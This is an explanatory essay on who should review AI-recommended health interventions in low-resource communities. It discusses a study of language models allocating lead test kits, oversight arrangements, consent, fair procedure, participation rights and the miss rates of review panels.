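# The ethics of human judgement over AI-recommended health interventions in low-resource communities

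## AI health advice and the people who can judge it

An AI-recommended health intervention is an action that an AI system proposes and people carry out to protect or improve someone's health. It may be a phone call to a new mother, a prescription, a referral to hospital, or the choice of which young people to train to share a prevention message with their friends. Somebody can usually review the advice before it is carried out and accept, change or reject it. The ethical question is who this person should be. A doctor can tell whether a dose is safe, but the patient may be the only person who knows that she cannot get to the clinic during its opening hours.

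The question is most pressing in low-resource settings, meaning places short of clinicians, money, medicines, equipment or connectivity. Many are in poor countries, though a poor district of a rich city also counts.

### Advice on one patient, advice on a whole population

Much medical AI is decision support software, which advises a person who makes the final decision. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in Kenyan clinics. A large language model (a program that produces text based on patterns in a large body of writing) is built into the electronic medical record. As the clinician types up a consultation, the model gives feedback on the diagnosis and treatment without being prompted. The clinician may follow, adapt or ignore the advice. Rejecting or changing an AI recommendation is called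 an override.

When software advises on one patient's care, a wrong suggestion threatens that patient, and the health worker seeing them is best placed to catch it. Mistakes are harder to notice when the software advises on how to divide scarce resources, such as test kits or home visits, across a population. Sending a kit to one district leaves another without it, and the families who lose out may never learn that anyone made a choice. Overlooked harms can easily arise this way, meaning harms that an intervention causes or allows and that nobody with the power to change them has noticed.

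Childhood lead testing is one example. Lead damages children's developing nervous systems, and in American cities old buildings and ageing water pipes add to the exposure. In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) asked language models to divide 1,000 blood test kits among Chicago's neighbourhoods, and then did the same for New York and Washington, D.C. They tested five set-ups of three commercial products (ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), in modes that search the web or reason at length before answering. The prompt listed four criteria: untested children, past lead exposure, the rate of elevated results per 1,000 tests, and the share of residents on public health insurance. It did not weight the criteria or supply the figures, which the models had to find themselves.

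To mark the answers, the researchers needed a ranking of their own. Their Priority Score for a neighbourhood is

PS = αP + βU + γH

where P is the prevalence of elevated blood lead among tested children, U the percentage of children without a test, and H the share of residents on public insurance. They fixed α at 0.5 and derived the other two weights from how closely public insurance tracks lead prevalence in each city. Then they named three high-risk areas per city and counted how many of the three each set-up had put in its own top three. Across all five set-ups the models found 21 out of a possible 45, which the paper reports as an average accuracy of 0.46. ChatGPT 5 in its Deep Research mode did best, with six of nine. Gemini found two.

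The average understates how bad the individual errors are. West Englewood has one of the two highest lead prevalences in Chicago, but no set-up ranked it in the top three. In New York, three of the five set-ups ranked Hunts Point–Mott Haven in the top three, though its recorded prevalence is very low compared with the neediest areas. ZIP code 20011 in Washington has almost twice the prevalence of any other area in the city, yet two set-ups left it out of their top three. One of them, Gemini, allocated 505 of its 1,000 kits to two ZIP codes with prevalence below the city average. Afane and colleagues attribute the errors to outdated data, which the models cited even where the same source had newer figures, and to articles that called a neighbourhood vulnerable without evidence.

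Some of this is arguably a disagreement about how to weight the factors. The models were not given the Priority Score, and the score is a judgement call (the paper's worked example and its printed algorithm calculate γ differently). Both ZIP codes that Gemini favoured have more than 40% of residents on public insurance, which the prompt described as "a strong indicator of community vulnerability", so the wording may have led Gemini to allocate kits there. But it is hard to think of a sensible weighting that leaves out ZIP code 20011.

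These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better on the same task. The more lasting worry is that readers may not notice the errors. According to the paper, the models' reports often looked detailed and well supported even where they departed from the evidence, so a health official without the test data would have had little reason to object. Such reports can easily lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny.

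### In the loop, on the loop, in command

"Keep a human in the loop" is the standard answer to such worries, and it can mean several things. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which endorsed a set of ethics guidelines by an expert group, distinguishes three arrangements:

- **Human in the loop:** a person intervenes in every decision cycle of the system. The Commission adds that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable".
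- **Human on the loop:** people can intervene while engineers design the system, and they monitor it once it is running.
- **Human in command:** people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. They may decide not to use it at all.

In the lead kit example, an official is in the loop if they check each allocation before the kits leave the warehouse. A team is on the loop if it helps design the allocation system and then tracks where the kits go and what the tests find. The city is in command if it can decide that a language model should not allocate the kits at all. The guidelines were voluntary and are separate from any binding duties of human review.

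People use "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that the first term covers both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring algorithm. The paper proposes a test based on cause and effect. A person is in the loop, as a "gate", if the process can produce no decision without them. A person is on the loop, as a "switch", if the process runs by default and they can stop or alter it. A compulsory signature is therefore a gate even if the signatory is inattentive, while a veto that lapses after an hour is a switch because the decision goes ahead if nobody uses it.

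Health programmes contain both gates, where a person must judge an AI recommendation before it takes effect, and switches, where a person can judge it but doesn't have to. Many people would call both "human in the loop", so it is practical to use the term for both. The difference still matters a good deal. If an AI recommends sending kits to the wrong district and a busy office does nothing, the kits stay in the warehouse under a gate but go out under a switch.

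Neither position guarantees that the person exercises any judgement. Baum and Laux stress that a person also needs the capacity, information and authority to intervene. They add that it matters whether the person forms a view independently of the machine or through it. A radiologist who reads the scan and knows the patient's history has her own evidence to compare with the model's output. An official who knows West Englewood only through the model's report has very little to compare it with, even if his approval is required.

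### Who can judge, and when

Three groups may judge AI health advice. Health professionals include doctors, nurses, pharmacists and epidemiologists, along with clinical officers, who deliver much of the primary care in Kenya after a three-year diploma. The target population is the people whose health the intervention aims to change. Stakeholders are others with a role or an interest in the intervention, such as programme staff, families, local leaders, health ministries and funders.

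The categories of professional, target population and stakeholder overlap. A community health worker is a local person with short training who gives basic care or advice, often unpaid or on a small stipend. She does some of a professional's work and may live on the same street as her patients. In the lead-testing example, the target population is small children, who cannot judge an allocation of test kits, so parents would have to speak for them. A parent is strictly a stakeholder, whose interests mostly match the child's but can differ. For example, a family that rents may fear what the landlord will do after a positive test.

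When people exercise judgement matters as much as who does it. The earliest chance comes at the design stage, when somebody decides what the system should aim for, which data it may use and whom it can recommend. Someone involved at that stage could have asked why the lead prompt included public insurance, or how much weight it should carry. In co-design, the people who will use a system or live with its effects help to shape it. Design decisions affect every later recommendation, but they are abstract, and harm is hard to see before it affects a particular person.

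Once the system is running, people can judge its recommendations one at a time, when each case is concrete and there is still time to prevent harm. But a reviewer who sees only one recommendation can't compare it with the others. One set-up in the lead study gave 120 of Chicago's kits to the South Lawndale neighbourhood. A clinic manager there would have no cause for complaint, and she couldn't tell from the delivery what had happened in West Englewood, elsewhere in the city.

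A pattern in the AI's recommendations shows up when people review the results after a month or a year. Baum and Laux observe that correction at this stage can change only what the system does next, not the decisions already taken. One way around this is a silent run, a trial period in which the AI produces recommendations that its users cannot see. Before any patient depends on the recommendations, reviewers can compare them with what staff did.

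The European Commission advises developers to consult the people a system may affect, and to do so throughout its life cycle, which would cover all of these moments. But consultation is a weak form of involvement. A mother on an advisory panel, a nurse who can override a recommendation and a ministry that can cancel the contract all have some influence, but only the ministry can stop the programme.

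### What changes where resources are scarce

Much of the thinking about human review assumes that a qualified person has a few minutes to spare. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues. The OECD's *Indicator overview* gives an average of 3.9 across its 38 mostly rich member countries in 2023, thirteen times as many. Even Türkiye, the lowest in the OECD, has 2.4. Specialists are scarcer still. *Medical specialists in LMICs*, a review of the evidence from low- and middle-income countries, cites a figure of 0.9 surgeons per 100,000 people for Uganda, against a benchmark of 20.

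This shortage is the main reason for bringing in the software, but it also means the obvious person to check the software is missing. The reviewer will often be a clinical officer with no senior colleague to ask, or a community health worker with less training. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. Extra testing also takes money and expert time, so a poor health system may struggle to provide either the oversight or the testing.

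Language models learn largely from the records and literature of high-income health systems, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that the models may be poorly suited to the diseases, note-taking style and supplies of a poorer one. The problem predates language models and also arises within rich countries. In 2022, Okolo noted in *Optimizing human-centered AI for healthcare in the Global South* that the vast majority of American diagnostic AI tools relied on patient data from just California, Massachusetts and New York.

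Okolo also recounts Google's use of an eye-screening system in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes can cause to the blood vessels of the eye. In earlier tests, its sensitivity and specificity had both exceeded 90%, but its developers had trained it on high-quality images. The clinics often had poor lighting, and the system could not handle the resulting pictures, so nurses had to retake them while the queue grew. The nurses noticed that the repeated flash made patients uncomfortable, which no accuracy figure would have shown, and they limited themselves to two attempts.

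Patients in low-resource communities have few other places to go. *Medical specialists in LMICs* cites a Lancet Commission on Global Surgery estimate that nine in ten people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries cannot get basic surgical care. Someone who gets bad advice in a well-supplied city can ask a second doctor, who may catch the mistake. Where there is no second doctor, the programme's own review may be the only check. Refusing the AI also carries risks, because care without it fails people too and a reviewer who blocks good advice can do harm. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system.

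Four questions apply to any such system: who judged the AI's advice, when they judged it, what power they had to change it, and which harms they found or missed. In the lead-testing study, three researchers judged the allocations after the models had finished. They had no power over any real kits, and they found that West Englewood was missing. They report no discussion with parents or city health staff, so nobody knows what else those people would have spotted.

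## The moral reasons for involving each group

Suppose a city official had noticed the gap in the lead-testing allocation and sent West Englewood its kits. Parents there could still complain that nobody had asked them. Whether that complaint has merit depends on why people should have a say. One common practical reason is that reviewers from different groups may notice different harms. This is a factual claim that could turn out to be wrong, but most of the moral reasons for involving people would hold even if it did.

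These reasons support different amounts of power. Someone with a right to be informed learns what the programme decided and why. An adviser can also give an opinion that the decision-maker has to consider. Someone with a veto can stop a recommendation, but only the decision-maker can choose what replaces it. An argument may be strong enough to justify one of these powers but not the next.

### Consent, and the choices it cannot settle

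The most familiar argument for involving patients is that competent adults have authority over what others do to their bodies. They may therefore refuse a treatment, however good the evidence for it and whether a person or an AI recommended it. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors a treaty on those rights, takes a similar position in *General Comment No. 14* (2000). It counts control over one's own health and body, and freedom from treatment without consent, as parts of the right to health. It also tells states not to withhold or deliberately misrepresent health information.

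By this argument, each patient may refuse treatment and should have the information she needs to decide. If a clinician has examined her and independently reached the same view as the software, the software's involvement may matter as little as which textbook the clinician read. The patient has a much better reason to want to know that software proposed the treatment if the clinician is passing on advice that the clinician couldn't have worked out or checked.

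One person's refusal can endanger others, though. Someone with infectious tuberculosis who declines treatment may infect the rest of the household. The committee accepts compulsory treatment in exceptional cases, to treat mental illness or control communicable disease, under specific and restrictive conditions. A state that limits rights to protect public health has to show that the limit is strictly necessary and the least restrictive available, and the limit should be temporary and open to review. A model's prediction that a man is a likely source of infection would not be enough evidence by itself.

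Consent is little help when the choice concerns a whole population. A mother in Chicago can refuse to let a nurse take her child's blood, but her refusal doesn't change how many kits her neighbourhood receives, and families in a neighbourhood that receives none have nothing to refuse. The city couldn't give every resident a veto over the allocation either. Every possible allocation, including the existing one, disadvantages somebody, so a few objectors could block them all.

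Harm can also affect a group as a whole. Nankya, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *Community engagement for artificial intelligence health research in Africa*, point out that AI systems draw on data from many people, so protecting each person's autonomy can leave the group unprotected. They follow the philosopher Kwame Gyekye, who held that a person is by nature a member of a community, and conclude that research ethics should protect communities as well as individuals. King, Doueiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence in Advancing Participatory Science*, recall that researchers in Arizona used DNA samples from the Havasupai, a Native American tribe, for research without their consent. Asking every donor for consent would have avoided that wrong, but findings about a tribe's DNA also concern relatives who never gave a sample.

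### Fair procedure when people disagree about priorities

If individual consent can't settle how to divide scarce resources, an agreed principle is one alternative, but Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, doubts that one is available. Fair-minded people disagree about how much priority the worst-off should get, and about whether many small benefits can together outweigh a large one. Rid, in *Justice and procedure*, gives the example of a costly chemotherapy that extends life by two months in roughly 60% of patients who have no other option. The money could pay for more effective treatments elsewhere, and reasonable people disagree about whether to fund the chemotherapy anyway to give desperate patients a last chance.

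Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin respond with a procedure called accountability for reasonableness. Its premise is that people who lose out from a decision are owed a process they have reason to accept as fair, even if they would have chosen differently. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels and Sabin (2008) set four conditions for this process. Publicity means that the grounds for the decision are open to everyone. Relevance means that the decision rests on reasons that stakeholders can agree bear on the matter. Revisability means that new evidence and arguments can change the decision, which in practice calls for some form of appeal. Enforcement means that somebody makes sure the other three conditions are met.

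The framework developed around American health insurers, but researchers have since applied it to much poorer health systems. *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* and *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, which examines a Ugandan hospital, both use it.

This standard would require a city that allocates lead kits by language model to publish its reasons and let a parent in West Englewood contest them. But the prompt in the lead-testing study set no weights, so a city using that prompt would have none to publish. It could publish the model's own report instead, but a parent would learn little from a report that looked convincing and was wrong.

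Rid would also require consistency. If a health provider funded the chemotherapy from January to June and refused it from July to December, each decision might be defensible, but similar patients would get different treatment for no good reason. The set-ups in the lead study ranked different areas first, so a city that switched products could change its priorities without anyone deciding to.

The original procedure gives the public a right to be informed and to appeal, while the health authority keeps the decision. Rid thinks this is too little. Publishing a decision on a website doesn't help people who don't know that anyone is setting limits, so Rid calls for active communication and for public involvement before the decision. Daniels values involvement only as a means to better deliberation and wider understanding, because he thinks these decisions lack real democratic representation.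 Rid replies that imperfect representation is still worth having, just as societies keep their criminal courts even though courts sometimes convict innocent people.

Badano (2018) has the more basic worry that the procedure leaves a large role for cost-effectiveness calculations, which can justify sacrificing individuals for the sake of groups. Badano also worries that it relies on intuition when values conflict, which lets custom and vested interests shape the result.

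Whether a fair procedure is enough to make a decision fair depends partly on what the procedure is for. Any result of an honest roulette spin is fair, because there is no right result apart from the spin. A criminal trial does have a right answer, and the procedure sometimes misses it. Rid argues that accountability for reasonableness is a third kind of case, in which justice rules out some options, such as discrimination by race or gender, and a fair process chooses among the rest. Daniels and Sabin agree that the decision must not discriminate. This requirement rules out blatant injustice but is less effective against unfairness that has become customary. A ministry that has always favoured city hospitals over rural clinics can usually find a respectable reason for doing so, and a model trained on the ministry's past spending may well recommend that it continue.

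### The right to take part in health decisions

In September 1978, delegations from 134 governments met in Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan, to discuss primary health care. Their declaration gives people the "right and duty to participate individually and collectively" in planning and carrying out their health care. According to a background report that the World Health Organization published with it in *Primary Health Care* (1978), communities need not accept conventional solutions that don't suit them. The health system has to explain the good and bad consequences and the relative costs of what it proposes. Communities should also keep programmes under review, and control the money they invest and the staff who provide the care.

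The declaration is based on the idea that health is a right, not a favour. Someone granting a favour can choose its form, but people with a right to health care have a claim to help shape how the government provides it. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights applied this idea when it interpreted the treaty's right to health as including participation in all health-related decisions, from the local to the international level.

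The committee lists certain core obligations that a state must meet even if it lacks resources. One is to adopt and periodically review a national health strategy through a participatory and transparent process. This obligation fairly clearly covers a ministry that uses AI to set national priorities, but a clinic that installs a diagnostic tool without holding a public meeting probably would not breach it. The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it, so a parent in Chicago can base a moral argument on it but not a legal claim.

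For most people, the right amounts to a share in decisions, somewhere between advising and deciding. The committee goes further for Indigenous peoples, saying that states should give them the resources to design, deliver and control their own health services. It also gives professionals a role, because services must be scientifically and medically sound as well as culturally appropriate, and this takes skilled staff. The committee doesn't say what to do when a service meets one of these standards but fails the other.

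*The Foundations of a Human Right to Health* reports a related complaint from Daniels, that the rights approach lacks a theory of justice and does not address priority setting. If two districts have an equal right to lead testing and there are kits for only one, the right can't settle which district gets them. In *Process is the point*, Gruskin and Daniels (2008) propose combining human rights with fair deliberation. This seems sensible, because the right explains why both districts should take part in the decision, and deliberation gives them a way to make it.

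### Partnership with communities that host research

AI health systems often reach poor communities first as research, in a trial or a pilot. In a 2004 paper, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues set out eight principles and 31 benchmarks for clinical research in developing countries. One of the principles is collaborative partnership. *HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis (PrEP)*, an appraisal of HIV prevention trials, expanded the scheme into a checklist of 101 items.

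The case for partnership is that researchers and sponsors stand to gain knowledge, publications and perhaps a product, while the host community carries risks. A community with few other sources of care has little bargaining power and may accept poor terms. *Collaborative partnership and the social value of clinical research* describes how partnership makes research more likely to address the community's actual health problems and bring worthwhile benefits, and how the community's agreement helps to avoid exploitation.

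Guideline 7 of the 2016 international guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) makes community engagement a duty. Applied Clinical Trials, in *Times Changing for Ethics Guidelines, too*, quotes the requirement that researchers involve communities "in an early and sustained manner", from the design of a study to the sharing of its results. The research protocol should describe the plan for this and identify the resources, so a promise to consult mothers about a calling programme should come with funding. The summary in *Revised international guidelines for ethical health-related human research* adds that ethical standards in low-resource settings should be no less stringent than in rich ones.

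Partnership supports giving the community a say in the study's design and, at least by implication, a collective veto over hosting it. Such a veto is easier to defend than one over ordinary care, because nobody is owed an experiment and a community that declines one gives up a chance of benefit rather than a treatment known to work.

The obvious weakness of basing the duty on research is that it seems to lapse when the research ends. Once a pilot becomes a routine service, or a company describes its study as product improvement, the ethics committee has nothing left to review. But the imbalance that justified partnership remains if the company keeps learning from patients who have nowhere else to go for care, and it would be odd for those patients' claim to depend on what the company calls its work.

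Finding the partner is a harder problem. Nankya and colleagues observe that AI researchers often use existing data and may never meet the people it describes, who can be scattered across clinics, social media and government databases. It may be impossible to trace them all. The people who will live with the system's recommendations are usually much easier to find, because the clinic or programme serves them. Even then, funders and institutions in rich countries often set the research agenda, so they may make the main choices before the first village meeting.

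Williams, in *The 2016 CIOMS guidelines and public-health research ethics*, notes that the guidelines focus on a group's individual members even in cluster trials, where researchers assign whole communities or clinics to one arm or the other. This gap leaves much of the group's protection to community engagement.

### Giving testimony the credit it deserves

All of this assumes that somebody listens when people speak. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers. In the central case, testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. A doctor might dismiss a woman's account of her pain because she is poor or left school early. He may misdiagnose her as a result, but on Fricker's view he wrongs her even if no medical harm follows.

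Software can make this worse because automation bias leads people to give a machine more credit, often when a patient's account conflicts with its output. If a model rates a woman as low risk and she says that something is badly wrong, a hurried clinician may treat the score as evidence and disregard her report. Nurses and community health workers can suffer the same injustice when doctors or developers dismiss what they report from the clinic.

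The argument justifies giving the speaker a real hearing, which means the power to advise but not to decide. A person can deserve to be believed about her own symptoms and still be wrong about the remedy.

People also sincerely believe false things, about vaccines for example, and a programme that acted on every such belief would hurt them. But Fricker objects to giving people less credit than they deserve, and a false claim may deserve little. Nankya and colleagues recommend starting with a "presumption of epistemic legitimacy", in which researchers take different ways of knowing at equal face value. They advise exploring the assumptions behind any misconception, on either side. A mother who wrongly thinks that a vaccine causes infertility may also be right that the last vaccination team was rude and left no one to deal with side effects, and a team that stops listening at the false claim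 will miss that complaint.

### What professionals owe their patients

The arguments so far mostly support involving patients and communities. The case for involving professionals rests instead on their responsibilities. A clinician invites patients to trust her judgement, and her licence makes her answerable for it. She can't meet that responsibility by passing on a recommendation she has not assessed. So she needs enough time and information to assess AI recommendations, and the power to reject any she believes to be unsafe.

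In *Stakeholder Participation for Legitimate Priority Setting*, Jansen, Baltussen and Bærøe (2018) extend the point to decisions about resources, arguing that health authorities owe a special account to anyone a decision may affect badly. This includes patients who lose a treatment or whose treatment loses its funding to something new. Jansen and colleagues also include staff who have to explain a decision to patients or carry out one they strongly disagree with. A nurse who must tell a family that their district has no lead kits has a stake in the allocation even though her own health is not at risk.

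The clinician's duty is owed to the patient, so it entitles her to withhold a treatment she thinks harmful but not to impose one she thinks beneficial. It is still reasonable to be suspicious of an argument based on this duty, because doctors have often used their responsibility for patients as grounds for overruling them. The patient must also consent, so a treatment that an AI recommends should go ahead only if both the clinician and the patient accept it.

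The same duty makes clinicians less reliable judges of how to share resources between patients. A good doctor advocates for the patient in front of her, but a fair procedure requires some impartiality between that patient and someone she has never met. Rid would make impartiality an explicit condition. A health authority needs clinicians' evidence on what a treatment does when it sets priorities, which is a reason to give them a strong voice in the decision but not to leave it to them alone.

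### Expertise, representation, burden and majorities

Four objections apply to nearly every argument for giving lay people a say. The first is that they lack expertise. Nankya and colleagues accept that many rural communities have had little exposure to the technology and find the concepts of AI research hard to grasp. Whether this matters depends on the question. A village meeting is a poor way to find out whether a drug dose is safe, but a good way to find out whether people can reach the clinic by four o'clock. Statistical training also gives no special authority on questions of values, such as whether to favour the worst-off district or the one where more children would benefit.

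Irfan and Sirvent (2025), in *Rethinking expertise in artificial intelligence ethics for global health*, go much further. They credit people who have lived with denied claims, debt or disability with "moral expertise", a practical knowledge of how AI decisions turn into burdens. They would let affected people set binding limits on an AI system, while technical experts would normally advise without a vote. Their examples of such limits include risk scores that are equally well calibrated in each subgroup, and similar error rates across groups. However, if a disease is more common in one group than another, an imperfect model generally can't satisfy both limits. Choosing between them is a value judgement that lay people are entitled to make, but they need to be told that the choice exists. The non-voting experts could tell them, provided the others take them seriously.

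Representation is a harder problem. Nankya and colleagues point out that "community" has no agreed definition. The people who come to meetings also tend to have more time and standing than those who don't. Women may be missing from both the meetings and the data. AI datasets tend to leave out informal workers, and 92% of women's employment in sub-Saharan Africa is informal, according to a figure Nankya and colleagues cite.

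How much it matters who represents a group depends on the power that person holds. Telling people about a decision requires no representative. An adviser needs relevant experience but no mandate, since others can weigh her advice on its merits. Someone who vetoes or decides on other people's behalf needs to be able to explain who chose her. Irfan and Sirvent suggest that community organisations nominate candidates and a public lottery picks among them. This keeps officials from choosing their favourites, though people who belong to no organisation still have no way to be chosen. Jansen and colleagues instead ask who stands to lose by the decision, which is easier to answer than who speaks for the whole village. The number of representatives also matters. Daniels draws this lesson from a study of committees that dealt with new medical technologies, in which one lay member on the cardiac committee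 was less effective than three on the cancer committee.

Participation also takes time, which many poor people can't spare. A market trader who spends a day reviewing an algorithm loses a day's income. The Alma-Ata declaration makes participation a duty as well as a right, and the accompanying report suggests that communities contribute labour and money. This is somewhat unfair, because patients in a rich city get reasonably safe software that regulators and hospital staff have checked, and nobody expects them to attend a meeting first. Irfan and Sirvent propose stipends, childcare and language support, while Jansen and colleagues think that repaying travel costs may be reasonable in some places. Neither paper estimates the hours involved or the total cost. Payment helps, but it may protect people better to ask them less often, and only when their answers can still change something. A right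 to take part should include the right to decline and still receive safe care.

Local majorities can be unjust, too. Suppose a model recommends sending HIV outreach workers to gay men, and a public meeting votes to exclude gay men from the programme. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights forbids such discrimination in health care, on grounds that include sexual orientation and HIV status, and even the poorest states must meet this duty immediately. States must also act against traditional practices that damage health, including female genital mutilation and feeding boys better than girls. The committee does not oppose custom in general, and it tells states not to obstruct traditional healing and preventive care.

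These limits protect minorities only if someone outside the local majority, such as a court, ministry or funder, enforces them. Outsiders have their own prejudices, and a national government may be more hostile to a minority than the minority's neighbours are. Members of the minority therefore need a way to appeal without going through the meeting that outvoted them.

### When a community rejects what clinicians recommend

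The arguments conflict most when a community rejects something that clinicians expect to save lives. Health chatbots could create such a case. Nankya and colleagues cite a review of 12 chatbots that found gains in vaccine acceptance and HIV testing. They also explain that many African communities value health care partly as a way for people to look after one another. A machine that takes over the conversation may seem to threaten that solidarity. For example, a district's nurses might want a chatbot because they expect more HIV tests and fewer deaths, but a village meeting might vote to keep it out.

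If the chatbot is part of a trial, the village should make the final decision. If it is an established service, the village has less authority to refuse it. Any villager can ignore the chatbot, but no one can refuse it on behalf of a neighbour who wants to ask about HIV in private and may have good reason not to speak up at a village meeting. The nurses should tell the village plainly what they expect it to lose by refusing, and find out whether people object to the chatbot itself or to losing the health worker's visits. If it is the visits, the programme could keep them and offer the chatbot to anyone who wants it.

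That solution works because each person can choose whether to use a chatbot. Other interventions affect the whole community. If a model recommends closing a small clinic to pay for a mobile team, everyone nearby has to live with the result, including those who opposed it. The clinicians' estimate of lives saved then carries a lot of weight, and people who can't vote, especially small children, have a large stake in the decision. But the village may have grounds to doubt the estimate. King and colleagues trace generations of mistrust in American health care to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. Overruling a community with a similar history could lead to more deaths later if people stop going to the clinic.

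It is hard to see a general rule here. The case for overruling the village is stronger when the expected deaths are more certain and more of them would be among people who had no vote. It is weaker if the health authority has not published its reasons, heard the objections or looked for a less drastic option, and in that case the authority cannot fairly blame the village for refusing.

The case is easier when a community wants something that clinicians think is useless or dangerous, such as antibiotics for every cough. People are entitled to an explanation and a hearing, and they may know something about the local illness that the clinicians don't. But a right to refuse treatment does not entitle them to any treatment they ask for, and a nurse who believes a drug will do harm should not hand it over just because people voted for it at a meeting.

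## How reviewers from different groups notice different harms

Apart from the moral case for participation, many supporters believe it makes programmes safer because people from different groups notice different harms. In *Which Humans?*, a paper for an American association of computing researchers, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) write that participatory approaches "help anticipate and mitigate harms early", but they give no data on this. The belief is easy to defend with arithmetic, though only for panels that treat objections in a certain way, and there is surprisingly little direct evidence for it.

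### A panel of three

Suppose an AI system recommends text messages for pregnant women, and a panel of three people reviews each message before it goes out. The numbers here are invented. One harm in five comes from a woman's life at home, and no clinician can see it. For example, a message might reveal her pregnancy on a phone she shares with her brothers. The rest are medical, such as advice that is wrong for someone with high blood pressure. Each clinician misses 30% of these, independently of the others.

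A clinician working alone misses all the harms at home and 30% of the medical ones:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

Suppose that one objection, or flag, is enough to stop a message. A harm then gets past three clinicians only if all of them miss it. For a medical harm the chance of this is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, so the panel misses 22% of all harms:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.22

Nearly all of the 22% is harm that occurs at home. Adding a fourth or even a tenth clinician would barely lower that figure, because a panel of only clinicians can never get it below 20%.

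Now replace one clinician with a woman enrolled in the programme. She misses 30% of the harms at home and 60% of the medical ones. On her own she would miss 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 54% of all harms, which makes her a worse reviewer than the clinician whose seat she took. Yet the panel now misses only 10%:

0.2 × (1 × 1 × 0.3) + 0.8 × (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.10

If everything else stays the same, the mixed panel does better as long as clinicians are unable to see at least about 4% of the harms, so the result doesn't depend on that share being as high as a fifth.

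Many committees, however, don't act on one person's objection. If it takes two flags to stop a message, the programme member can never stop a harm at home, because neither clinician will second her. The mixed panel then fails to stop any of these harms, just as the three clinicians did, and it is also weaker on the medical ones. Three clinicians fail to raise two flags on a medical harm if all of them miss it (0.027) or only one notices it (3 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.189), for a total probability of 0.216. The mixed panel fails if all three miss it (0.054), only one clinician notices it (2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.252), or only the programme member does (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.036), for a total of 0.342.

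Three clinicians: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.216 = 0.37

Two clinicians and a programme member: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.342 = 0.47

The same woman with the same knowledge therefore lowers the panel's miss rate from 22% to 10% under one rule but raises it from 37% to 47% under the other.

The one-flag rule also stops harmless messages. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages, a panel of three stops 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of them. Requiring two flags reduces this to about 3%. If 50 of every 1,000 recommended messages are harmful, the mixed panel stops 45 of those under the one-flag rule, along with 257 harmless ones, some of which might have brought a sick woman to the clinic in time. Wrong flags do less damage if a flag only triggers a second review, but a low-resource programme may have no one to spare for it.

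One compromise lets the programme member stop a message by herself but requires the clinicians to agree with each other. The table compares this with the simpler rules.

| Panel | What stops a message | Harms missed | Harmless messages stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clinicians | Any one flag | 22% | 27% |
| Two clinicians, one programme member | Any one flag | 10% | 27% |
| Three clinicians | Any two flags | 37% | 3% |
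| Two clinicians, one programme member | Any two flags | 47% | 3% |
| Two clinicians, one programme member | Her flag, or both clinicians' flags | 30% | 11% |

Clinicians who trained in the same way probably miss many of the same medical harms, so a panel of three would do worse than the calculation suggests. Discussion could help the mixed panel under the two-flag rule, because the programme member could explain the problem with the shared phone and persuade a clinician who had overlooked it. But she may keep quiet in front of two doctors, or they may give her word too little credit, which Fricker calls testimonial injustice. A one-flag rule would then work like a two-flag rule in practice, because her concern alone would not be enough.

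### The theorem that diversity can beat ability

The programme member helps in this example because she knows something the clinicians don't. A well-known theorem seems to support a stronger claim for diverse groups. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argue that a team picked at random can do better than a team of the best individuals.

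In their model, a problem has a finite set of possible solutions, and a function V gives each solution x a value. One solution, x*, has the highest value. A problem solver is a search rule φ that starts from any x and stops at φ(x), which is at least as good. Her ability is the average value of the points where she stops, taken over all starting points. Team members might take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, and the team as a whole gets stuck only at a solution that none of them can improve. The theorem also makes three assumptions about the population from which the team comes:

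- **Difficulty:** no solver reaches x* from every starting point.
- **Diversity:** for every solution other than x*, at least one solver will move on from it.
- **Uniqueness:** one solver is better than all the rest.

Hong and Page consider solvers drawn at random from this population, with repeats allowed. They prove that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers outperforms the best N₁ solvers from a pool of N. The best solvers in a very large pool are all alike, so they get stuck in the same places.

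They also ran a simulation in which solvers looked for high values on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver could make jumps of three fixed lengths between 1 and 12. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56 and teams of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.53. With teams of twenty, the gap fell to less than one point.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticizes both results in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She points out that the theorem is false as Hong and Page state it, because a solver may move from one solution to another of equal value without improving anything. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this, but she thinks the repaired theorem is trivial. Its assumptions already guarantee that the whole population working together always finds x* and that the best solver alone sometimes doesn't.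 Copies of the best solver do no better than one, since they all search identically.

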